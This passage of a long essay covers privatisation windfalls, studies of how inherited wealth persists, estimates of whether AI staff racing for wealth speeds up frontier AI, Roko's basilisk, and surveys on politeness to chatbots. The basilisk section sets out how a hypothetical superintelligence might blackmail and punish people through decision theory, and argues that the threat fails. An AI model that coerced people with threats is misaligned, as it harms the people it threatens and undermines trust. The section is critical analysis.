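| Sibneft | Boris Berezovsky | 51% | $107m | $128m | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | Vladimir Potanin | 38% | $230m | $264m | 13% |
| Surgutneftegaz | its managers | 40% | $88m | $288m | 69% |
| LUKoil | its managers | 5% | $41m | $383m | 89% |

The three oligarchs in the table together saved about $185 million, and the managers saved $542 million. Governments elsewhere have typically sold shares in state companies at about a third below the market price, so the oligarchs' discounts do not look extraordinary. Of the 87 Russians on the 2008 Forbes list of billionaires, only eight had any connection to these auctions.

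Comparing what the winners paid with the market price understates their gain, however. The market price was for small stakes, whereas 45 or 51% of a company could bring control of it. It was also low partly because investors expected the Communists to win the presidential election of June 1996 and cancel the deals. George Soros reportedly offered to bet a hundred to one on that. With a television network and a great deal of money on their side, the lenders could help Boris Yeltsin win. Measured against the market value after his victory, the three oligarchs' discounts were between 28 and 53%.

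Treisman argues more persuasively that the auctions were not a last chance to get rich. Russian shares crashed in 1998, and an investor who put $150 million into a broad selection of them that September would have had $8.4 billion by May 2008. The same sum invested in November 1995, when the auctions began, would have grown to $5.2 billion. The later opportunity was better and was open to anyone with cash, which few Russians had.

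Dividing Russia's stock market equally would not have made anyone rich at the time. In October 1995, all its shares were worth about $19 billion, or $128 for each of 148 million Russians. Ten years later the market was worth $549 billion, or about $3,700 each, so most of the gain went to people who could afford to keep their shares.

Income inequality in Russia rose very quickly. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the top 1% received less than 6% of all income in 1989. Their share reached about 16% by 1996 and peaked at more than 26% in 2008, before settling at 20 to 22%. The poorest half's share fell from about 30% to less than 10% by 1996, largely because pensions and low wages rose more slowly than prices, which increased almost 5,000-fold in six years. By 2015, the poorest half's share had recovered to only about 18%. Russian billionaires' wealth equalled 25 to 40% of national income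 between 2005 and 2015, compared with 5 to 15% in the United States, Germany and France.

In the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, the top 1% receive only 10 to 14% of income. Novokmet and colleagues think the speed of Russia's privatisation is a plausible reason that Russia's share is higher, because small groups could buy vouchers cheaply amid the chaos. They cannot separate this from other causes, such as wider pay gaps and foreign ownership of much of eastern Europe's capital. Their estimates of Russia's wealth distribution rely mostly on the Forbes list and are rougher than their income estimates.

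### How secure the winners were

Russia has stayed very unequal for thirty years, but many of the people at the top have changed. By the end of 2003 Yukos was worth $32.8 billion, so a stake the size of the one Khodorkovsky's group had bought for $160 million would have been worth nearly $15 billion. Khodorkovsky had begun to finance opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and he spent ten years in prison. The tax authorities sent Yukos enormous bills, and the state sold the company's main oilfields to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days.

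Efficient management did not protect Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose company Yukos increased its pre-tax profits 36-fold between 1996 and 2001. Treisman credits the oligarchs' companies with much of Russia's growth after 1999. Berezovsky, who had helped Vladimir Putin to power, fled abroad in 2000. His former partner Roman Abramovich stayed on good terms with the Kremlin and sold most of Sibneft to the state gas company Gazprom in 2005 for about $13 billion. Potanin kept his stake in Norilsk Nickel.

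Loyalty has protected owners less reliably since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Prosecutors have asked the courts to confiscate many companies, sometimes on the grounds that their privatisation thirty years earlier was illegal. The Moscow law firm NSP put the value of confiscated assets at about $50 billion in the three years to mid-2025. Konstantin Strukov, a gold-mining billionaire and regional politician in Putin's party, was among those who lost their companies. In 2024 Russia's constitutional court ruled that time limits do not apply to confiscation in corruption cases, so owners cannot count on becoming safer over time.

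Rich Russians had moved money abroad to protect themselves from their own government. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that by 2015 they held about as much financial wealth offshore as the whole population held in Russia. But holding assets abroad exposed them to Western governments, which in 2022 froze many of the richest Russians' houses, yachts and bank accounts.

When a Russian billionaire's companies are confiscated, they go to the state or to new favourites, so the people who sold their vouchers get no richer. Russia's experience is a reason to doubt that a fortune made in time will be safe, but it gives little reassurance to people who fear being left out.

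### What a windfall did for children and grandchildren

The oligarchs' children are only now reaching middle age, but a land lottery that the state of Georgia held in 1832 has let economists follow a windfall for longer. The land belonged to the Cherokee, whom the United States was forcing out. Almost every adult white man in the state took part, and officials drew names from one drum and slips from another. Most slips were blank, but more than 18,000 gave the winner a plot of 160 acres, which he could sell at once without seeing it.

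A lottery helps isolate the effect of wealth, because rich parents usually differ from poor ones in more than money. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016), in *Shocking Behavior*, identified about 14,300 eligible men, found which of them had won, and traced their families through the census for nearly 50 years. In 1850 the winners were still about $750 richer than the losers, or roughly five years of an unskilled labourer's pay.

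The money did very little for the next generation. Winners had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no richer in 1860 or 1870 and had no better jobs in 1880, and the winners' grandchildren were no more likely to be able to read. Bleakley and Ferrie calculate that if the winners had divided the extra wealth among their children, each son would have been about $140 richer in 1870, a gain their data rule out.

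The Civil War destroyed much of the South's wealth before 1870, which might have hidden a lasting gain, but the sons had shown no clear advantage in 1860 either. Errors in matching people by name also tend to make effects look smaller. The prize was close to the median man's wealth, which could transform a poor family's life but was far less than $44 million in Anthropic shares.

Some Oklahoma farmers won much more. Settlers claimed plots there from 1889 without knowing that some had oil underneath. Owners of plots with oil received royalties, usually an eighth of the oil's value, and could expect between $160,000 and $18 million in today's money. *The Long-Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (Ellsworth, Fillmore and colleagues, 2023) compared these owners' children with those of neighbours who had no oil.

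By 1940 the lucky families' children were two percentage points more likely to own a home than the neighbours' children, 52% of whom owned one. They had no more education and no higher wages, though those who were 18 or younger when drillers found the oil worked about two hours less a week. These preliminary figures probably understate the effect, because some settlers had moved away before anyone found oil and the records disagree about where the wells were. Even so, they suggest the children lived somewhat more comfortably but did not join a new upper class.

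Fortunes shrink partly because heirs divide them. If each parent has three children and leaves them equal shares, each great-grandchild gets a twenty-seventh of the original fortune. With 30 years between generations, the fortune would have to grow by about 3.7% a year, after the family's spending, for each heir to be as rich as the founder. That was hard for a farming family in Georgia, but it would be easy if capital earned the 20% a year that Trammell and Patel think possible after full automation.

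### Families that lost their wealth and recovered

Other families lost much of their wealth and still recovered within two generations. In 1860, slaves made up a large part of the wealth of the richest white households in the American South, and emancipation wiped out that part. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares households that were equally wealthy before the war but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those that held more in slaves were much poorer by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

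Marriage seems to have helped the families recover. In an earlier version of the study, Ager and colleagues found that the sons married into other former slaveholding families, and that the grandsons overtook the comparison group in education and occupation. Skills passed from father to son appeared to matter less. The study compares groups of once-wealthy white Southerners with each other, so it shows that the worst-hit families regained their place among their peers, but not that the whole class became as rich as it had been.

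Formerly enslaved people started with no property and few connections. Bleakley and Ferrie cite the economist Bruce Sacerdote's finding that their descendants took about two generations to match the literacy and schooling of black Americans whose ancestors had been free before the Civil War. That was an advance, but free black families were far poorer than white ones.

The Chinese Communists tried unusually hard to stop an old elite from returning. They took the landlords' land around 1950, killed many of them, and later closed schools and universities during the Cultural Revolution. Alberto Alesina and colleagues, in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, found that these measures largely eliminated the elite's advantage in the next generation. But the old elite's grandchildren now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. This is a much smaller advantage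 than owning the village's land gave their grandparents. The economists attribute it to values and knowledge that parents passed on and to family networks that survived.

The longest record comes from Florence, where the economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in the city's 1427 tax census to tax records from 2011. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5% more than people whose surname was at the 10th, and the gap in wealth is somewhat larger. Some families are also overrepresented among today's lawyers, bankers, doctors and goldsmiths.

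It is surprising that any difference is left, because if each generation kept half of its parents' advantage, less than a millionth would remain after 20 generations. The study estimates that about 4% remains, which would require each generation to keep about 85%. However, the data omit families that died out or left Florence, and the families that remained may have been unusually successful. An ancestor's earnings in 1427 also have too small an effect on an individual to explain why anyone in Florence is poor today.

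These studies seem to conflict with the Georgia lottery because they measure different things. The lottery gave ordinary families only money. Elite families in China and Florence had money but also education, contacts and habits, which were harder to confiscate. An office manager who became rich at Anthropic may therefore pass on less than one would expect from their wealth, and an old professional family may pass on more.

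### Landowners in an industrial country

An elite can also lose its position without having its property confiscated. Britain's landowners kept their property, controlled Parliament and had plenty of money to invest when industry took off, yet they lost their dominance, though this took more than a century. Rents rose at first because growing towns needed food, and until 1846 Parliament protected landowners with tariffs on imported grain. Landowners also kept their estates whole by leaving nearly everything to the eldest son. In the 1870s a few thousand families still owned most of the country's land.

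Then railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America. Wheat prices fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell too. Meanwhile, most working men had gained the vote. Parliament introduced a tax on large inheritances in 1894 and raised its top rate to 40% by 1919 and 80% by 1949. During the First World War, some heirs died soon after their fathers, so their families had to pay the tax twice within a few years, and many sold their land.

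A family's fortune depended heavily on where its land was. The Marquesses of Bute owned coalfields and docks around Cardiff and became immensely rich. The Grosvenors owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and they are still among the richest families in Britain. An equally rich family with wheat land in Essex made no such gains. Few landowners in 1780 could have known which land would become so valuable, just as few investors today can know whether chips, electricity or models will be scarce in 2050.

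The British case supports Gelong's comparison of today's technology elite with Europe's aristocrats, but a reversal could be slow, since someone born poor in 1780 would not have lived to see the landowners decline.

### Without wages to fall back on

In all these cases labour still had value. A man who lost the Georgia lottery could earn as much as the prize was worth in about five years of unskilled work. Russians who sold their vouchers for a few dollars could still earn a wage. Average income per adult in Russia was about 40% higher in 2016 than in 1989, although the poorest half gained little or nothing. If AGI made human work worthless, people without capital would have no wages to save, and even a gap as small as the Georgia prize might never close.

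The recoveries depended on work as well. Education and contacts helped the grandchildren of Chinese landlords because employers paid more for educated, well-connected people. After full automation, a rich family that lost its shares might have no better chance of recovering than anyone else. Money would then matter more than it did in Georgia or Florence, which supports the argument for securing some now.

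New industries might also do less to change who is rich. Many British factory owners began with little money and grew rich because landowners could not do what they did. If owners of capital can buy unlimited AI labour, they may not need to leave such openings to others.

War, inheritance taxes, state seizure and division among many heirs could still break up fortunes when nobody works for a living. But people with no capital would gain only if the new owners, or the governments that collected the taxes, chose to share.

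## Whether the personal race speeds up frontier AI development

People who race to get rich before AGI might bring AGI forward, because many of them do so by working for or funding the companies trying to build it. Everyone would then have less time to prepare, including the people racing.

The personal race could speed up frontier AI development by bringing more researchers into frontier firms, making it cheaper for those firms to raise money, or persuading staff to work longer hours. It could also give more people a financial interest in fast releases and light regulation. If enough people believe that AGI is coming whatever they do, fewer will refuse to build it.

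### A game in which everyone joins and everyone loses

Suppose 1,000 engineers can each join a frontier AI firm, where they would earn $2 million more than anywhere else. Each engineer who joins brings AGI slightly closer, and each of the 1,000 would pay $5,000 to prevent that. Joining therefore leaves an engineer $1,995,000 better off than staying out, whatever the other 999 do. But if all of them join, the harm adds up to $5 million each, and each ends up $3 million worse off than if nobody had joined.

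| Engineers who join | Result for each who joins | Result for each who stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
| 300 | $0.5m gain | $1.5m loss |
| 400 | $0 | $2m loss |
| 1,000 | $3m loss | – |

The second row may be closest to real life, because frontier firms have few jobs. The engineers who get hired make money, and those who don't bear most of the harm.

The result depends on how much harm each recruit does. If each did $1,000 of harm instead of $5,000, all 1,000 engineers could join and each would be $1 million better off. If they all join, they end up worse off only when the harm per recruit exceeds $2,000, so it matters a great deal whether an extra engineer speeds up AGI.

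AI companies face a similar problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The engineers in the game would all gain from a binding agreement to stay out, but that would be much harder to arrange among thousands of strangers than among a handful of companies.

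### What an extra researcher adds

When Meta hires someone from OpenAI, the number of people working on frontier models stays the same. The move can still speed up the industry, because researchers know things that companies do not publish, such as how to mix training data and which experiments failed. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe", according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Zhou Chang, who had worked on training Alibaba's multimodal models, moved to ByteDance in 2024 and soon helped it make the advances behind its video model Seedance. Some candidates reveal their team's methods during job interviews.

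Copying a rival's methods mostly helps a company that is behind to catch up, though a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. Poaching also disrupts the teams that lose people. ByteDance's research group, Seed, lost nearly 70 key technical staff in one year. In its most important fields, it keeps two similarly able teams so that it still has one if a competitor hires the other.

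People who are new to the field add more than people who switch employers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes both human and AI work, and compute is the computing power available for research. If a company with 1,000 researchers hires one more, labour rises by 0.1% and progress speeds up by about 0.055%. Over a year, that brings the company's results forward by about five hours.

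The formula treats all researchers as equally productive, but the top ones are clearly more productive than the rest. A recruiter quoted in the 华尔街见闻 article said only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. One of them could make a difference of far more than five hours. But most people with that much experience probably entered the field before the fear of a permanent underclass spread in 2025.

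In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. That progress depends on researchers' ideas, but researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

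It is hard to divide the credit between the researcher who thinks of a new method and the company that buys the chips, because some gains require both. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help small models very little and large ones a lot. In his invented example, a method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

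AI now does part of the research. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative view that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

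Both numbers are uncertain. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

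Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company with more productive researchers also has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. On either estimate, extra human staff explain little of the recent acceleration.

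A new recruit may now matter less, depending on how researchers use AI. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. If AI doubles everyone's output, a recruit adds twice as much work but the same percentage of the total. That percentage shrinks every year if AI agents increasingly do research on their own.

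### Money and working hours

Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not Anthropic. The purchase helps the company only by supporting the share price, which lets it raise more money when it next issues shares. Suppose people trying to escape the underclass pushed the price up by 5% and Anthropic then sold $80 billion of new shares. It would receive about $4 billion extra, less than half a percent of the $895.4 billion it has committed to spend on computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, that much extra computing power would speed up progress by about 0.2%, or two days over three years.

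Customers are probably a more important source of money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute. Some of that revenue comes from people who are afraid of falling behind, such as the mathematicians who spend $200 a month on AI, so people with this fear may fund AI companies more by subscribing than by buying shares.

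People who work longer hours may not get much more done. The economist John Pencavel found that British munitions workers in the First World War made little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour one. Research is different from factory work, but a researcher who is waiting for an experiment to finish also gains little by staying late. Founders who build products on top of other companies' models do not directly advance the frontier, however long they work. There are no good figures on how many frontier researchers work longer because they fear ending up in a permanent underclass.

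### Campaign money and what staff want

Shares give staff a reason to dislike rules that delay new models. If such a rule lowered the share price by 10%, an engineer with $20 million in shares would lose $2 million.

The AI industry has tried to influence regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms. The AI groups backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promoted them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

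The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracks the AI groups' spending, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from people who run or invest in OpenAI. Together with Public First, a network that favours regulation, it spent $50.7 million in the primaries. The two networks spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one losing candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature.

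The general election went badly for the industry. By the morning after the vote, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which crypto and AI super PACs had spent money, and the side they backed had lost nine. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that they had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. The money may still have had some effect, since legislators who saw what happened to Bores might hesitate to propose a bill of their own.

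However, this spending is weak evidence about the personal race. Executives and large investors had reasons to oppose regulation long before engineers in their twenties started worrying about an underclass, and would still have those reasons if the worry disappeared.

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took a different position from Leading the Future. They included Amodei, Kaplan and other Anthropic co-founders who now have more than $20 billion each, so people with a huge stake can still ask for government involvement. But they risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and it did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have been only about one in eight of the two companies' staff. It would be stronger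 evidence if employees supported a specific limit that delayed their own company's next model.

Social pressure may also keep people building. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" has become a label for pessimists who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution, and that the label discourages impressionable young people from working on safety. Many of the researchers Sun interviewed also believe the technology is inevitable. In the game, an engineer who believes this counts the harm of joining as zero instead of $5,000. That is nearly correct for one engineer, but if all 1,000 join for this reason, their combined work makes AGI arrive early.

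### If somebody else would take the job

If an engineer turns down a job at Anthropic, the company will soon hire someone else. If the next candidate is 90% as good, the engineer who accepts adds only a tenth of a researcher's work, and the five hours shrink to half an hour. If a compute shortage limits how many researchers a company can use, extra applicants may not increase its staff at all.

This argument works for most individuals but is weaker for large groups. If thousands of people stopped applying, companies would have to accept worse candidates or pay more. It is also weak for the few people who can lead a major training run. If the replacement comes from another frontier firm, that firm then has a vacancy, which someone from outside the field may eventually fill.

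The replacement might also be less careful. *Pacing the Frontier* shows that some insiders use their position to argue for caution. Outsiders may also be unable to do some kinds of safety research. *The Checklist*, an essay on how Anthropic might succeed at AI safety, argues that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. On this view, a safety researcher who refuses on principle to work at a frontier company leaves the most dangerous systems to people who worry less about them.

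*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related argument by Amodei about competition for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence at the same time, which encourages its competitors to do the same. He also suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place without advancing the frontier. Amodei's method gives careful people a reason to join, but it works only if they would have turned the job down without the safer practice. If people join mainly for the shares, competitors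 have a reason to offer more shares.

Decisions by companies and governments can change the pace of AI development much more than an individual's choice of job. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* sets out the view that AI has advanced largely because companies keep buying more chips, and that progress would slow after 2030 if further growth cost trillions of dollars. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If each new recruit at a company of 1,000 researchers sped up progress by five hours over a year, it would take about 1,800 recruits to offset that delay. The real number would be higher because each extra recruit adds less than the last.

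### How large the effect could be

Nobody has measured how much of the industry's research labour comes from people who would be doing something else if they did not fear being left behind. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how different shares would change the duration of work that would otherwise take three years.

| Extra research labour because of the race | Increase in the speed of progress | Time saved over three years |
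|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 12 days |
| 10% | 5% | 8 weeks |
| 30% | 16% | 5 months |

The last row is hard to believe, because this fear would have to account for nearly a quarter of all research labour. High salaries, interesting problems and a wish to make AI safe would attract most researchers anyway. If AI agents already do half the work independently, 10% more people means only 5% more labour, and the eight-week effect shrinks to four weeks. An effect of between a few days and two months therefore seems plausible.

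The political effect could be as large even if lobbying rarely changed the outcome. If people lobbying to protect their shares reduced the chance of a one-year delay by ten percentage points, they would bring AGI forward by about five weeks on average. But it is unclear how much of that lobbying the personal race would cause.

Better data could narrow these estimates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their compute. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to check the compute figures. These numbers would help in estimating how much human researchers still contribute, but wouldn't explain why they took the job. Companies could ask new staff what they would have done without the job, and researchers could track where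 people who turned down offers went.

Anthropic's next release of staff shares may provide a test, because some employees will then have enough money to retire. If many leave and Anthropic's progress slows compared with its competitors', that would suggest that the prospect of wealth had been keeping useful people at work. If many leave and progress doesn't slow, other people or AI were able to replace them.

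## Trying to please a future superintelligence in advance

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it, and that people who understood this might help out of fear. The idea became famous as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because if the argument is right, just hearing it puts a person in danger.

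Few people have acted on the basilisk. Many more say "please" to chatbots, and some say they do it in case the machines take over. Others write essays for future AIs to read. These people are addressing the AI itself, while a person who buys shares in an AI company is betting on its human owners.

### How a future AI could threaten the past

Roko's argument borrows from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk* gives an example in which each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, each earns more by defecting, so causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends defecting.

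Now suppose the players are exact copies of each other. They will make the same choice, so each will get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they don't. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory for such cases, in which each player chooses as if deciding for both copies.

The copies don't have to be perfect. If the other player's choice matches yours with probability q, cooperating earns an average of 10q dollars and defecting earns 15 − 14q. On this reasoning, cooperating is the better choice when q is above 62.5%.

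The same reasoning can apply when the two parties live at different times. Suppose Alice is alive now and Bob is an AI that will exist later. Alice has read Bob's source code and knows that he will harm her unless she leaves him money. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to pay.

Once Bob exists, hurting Alice cannot change what she did. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he won't hurt her, and Alice will know this from his code and keep her money. If he follows timeless decision theory, he treats Alice's prediction of him like a choice made by a copy of himself. If he were the sort of agent that lets her off, she would have foreseen that and paid nothing, so he carries out the threat.

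Roko applied this to the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped somebody would build, which would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Such an AI could prevent a great deal of suffering, so it would want to exist as early as possible. Roko suggested that it might punish people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. It would have no reason to punish people who had never imagined being punished, because the prospect could not have influenced them.

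Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI, as Rob Bensinger explained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). When another user objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' door, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

### Why the threat fails

Alice could read Bob's code, but nobody can read the code of a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Someone who fears the basilisk would have imagined an AI that punishes people whatever the real AI turned out to be like. The real AI cannot strengthen that past fear by carrying out the threat, so punishing people would use up resources and gain it nothing.

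Yudkowsky argued on Reddit in 2014 that a blackmailing AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never used resources to carry it out. To rule out a bluff, the victim would need to know a great deal about how the AI reasons. He thought nobody, himself included, knew enough to be vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried to be.

A commenter on the wiki article suggests that an AI might punish people to establish its credibility. That would make sense if it still had opponents to frighten, but it could frighten them more directly by punishing active resisters than by punishing someone who had failed to donate in 2010.

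People can also make threats unprofitable by refusing to give in. Suppose a blackmailer gains g from each victim who obeys, spends c on punishing each one who refuses, and expects victims to obey with probability p. A threat that the blackmailer really intends to carry out is worth making only if:

pg > (1 − p)c

If a blackmailer gains $100 from each victim who obeys and spends $20 carrying out the threat against each one who refuses, more than one victim in six must obey for the blackmailer to profit. If everyone is known to refuse, the threat always loses money.

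Yudkowsky has suggested a softer rule for unfair demands. Suppose two people can share $10 only if they agree how to split it, and one insists on $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the person demanding $6 would average just under $5, slightly less than they would get by asking for half. Nobody has proved that a rule of this kind protects against all blackmail, and frightened people may not stick to it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that knowing an argument can push a mind to act on its conclusion. That may be true of an anxious reader, but it doesn't give a future AI a reason to punish people who ignore the argument.

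It is also easy to imagine an AI that demands the opposite. Roko's AI would punish people for not trying hard enough to save the world, but the blogger Ziz LaSota, whom The New York Times quoted in 2025, had come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying.

Suppose someone gives each of these threats a one-in-a-million chance and considers the punishment as bad as losing $1 billion. Each threat then has an expected cost of $1,000, and avoiding one means accepting the other. The chances need not be equal, since an AI might be more likely to favour its builders than its opponents. If Roko's version were twice as likely, helping would be better by $1,000. But nobody has any evidence for such numbers, and this reasoning could justify any demand if the imagined punishment were large enough.

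Pascal's wager is the argument that people should believe in God because heaven and hell outweigh anything they give up on earth. It has the same weakness, since it does not establish which god to believe in. The anthropologist Beth Singler compares the two arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* and treats the basilisk as a form of implicit religion.

A more ordinary version of the threat doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. People could deliberately build an AI that punishes anyone who didn't help them, with each person joining out of fear that the others would succeed. The threat would then come from living people, whom governments could arrest.

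### How a deleted post became famous

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted his post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he wanted to spare other readers the nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail.

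He later said that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He had worried that some variant might work, and he thought even a small risk justified deleting the post because nobody could benefit from reading it. He also admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish. His explanation is believable, but he had written of "a genuinely dangerous thought" in his original comment, so outsiders had some reason to conclude that he took the threat seriously.

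Most of the LessWrong users who replied to Roko rejected the argument, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reported that only a few people on the forum took it very seriously. But the ban made the story spread. Users could not explain their views on the forum, so for years most people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki, whose editors assumed that the forum believed in it. In 2014 Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

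The basilisk then reached pop culture. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and Elon Musk contacted her in 2018 after thinking of the same pun. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes how they met. Publicity for a later Grimes song included the joke that listening to it would make future AI overlords "less likely to delete your offspring".

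### Why people say "please" to chatbots

Sam Altman made a similar joke in April 2025. When a user on X asked how much people's politeness had cost OpenAI in electricity, Altman answered, "Tens of millions of dollars well spent — you never know." Quartz noted his cheeky tone, and the figure is probably not a careful estimate.

TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports the best figures on this motive, from a December 2024 survey of 510 Americans and 518 Britons by the publisher Future. About half of the respondents used AI, and 67% of the American users and 71% of the British users said they were polite to it. Most of the polite users said it was the nice or right thing to do, but 18% in the United States and 17% in Britain said they were polite in case of a robot uprising.

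That is 12% of AI users in each country, or only about 60 people in the whole survey. The percentages for the two reasons add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose between them. Someone who was polite out of habit or to get better answers had no accurate option. Some people probably picked the uprising as a joke.

Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in which 39% thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day count for or against them. That figure doesn't show how many people are polite for that reason. When the survey asked about reasons, 68% said it was just their way to be nice and 29% said that everyone deserves good manners, human or not, according to iHeart's *Should we be polite to our AI overlords?* (2024). Young people were the most likely to be polite, with 56% of Generation Z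 polite to AI compared with 39% of baby boomers.

Politeness still seems common. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reports a share close to the British figure from two years earlier. But 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year, according to a study by the company Searchable (NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*). A survey by the software company Tidio found that people are often polite and rude in the same conversation (TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*). Someone who expected a superintelligence to read the transcript would probably be more careful.

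### Whether manners improve the answers

Some people are polite to AI because they think it gets them better answers. A marketing executive told TechRadar that polite prompts can improve AI performance by up to 30%, but experiments have found much smaller effects, and sometimes politeness made performance worse.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, each written in five tones from very polite to very rude. GPT-4o got 80.8% right when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference equivalent to two questions out of 50.

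*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found mostly the reverse in GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. In 27 of 36 comparisons, the models were less accurate with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones. Chance alone would produce about 18, although the comparisons overlap and so are not independent. The effects were small. On professional law questions, for example, Llama scored 1.93 percentage points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed with tone.

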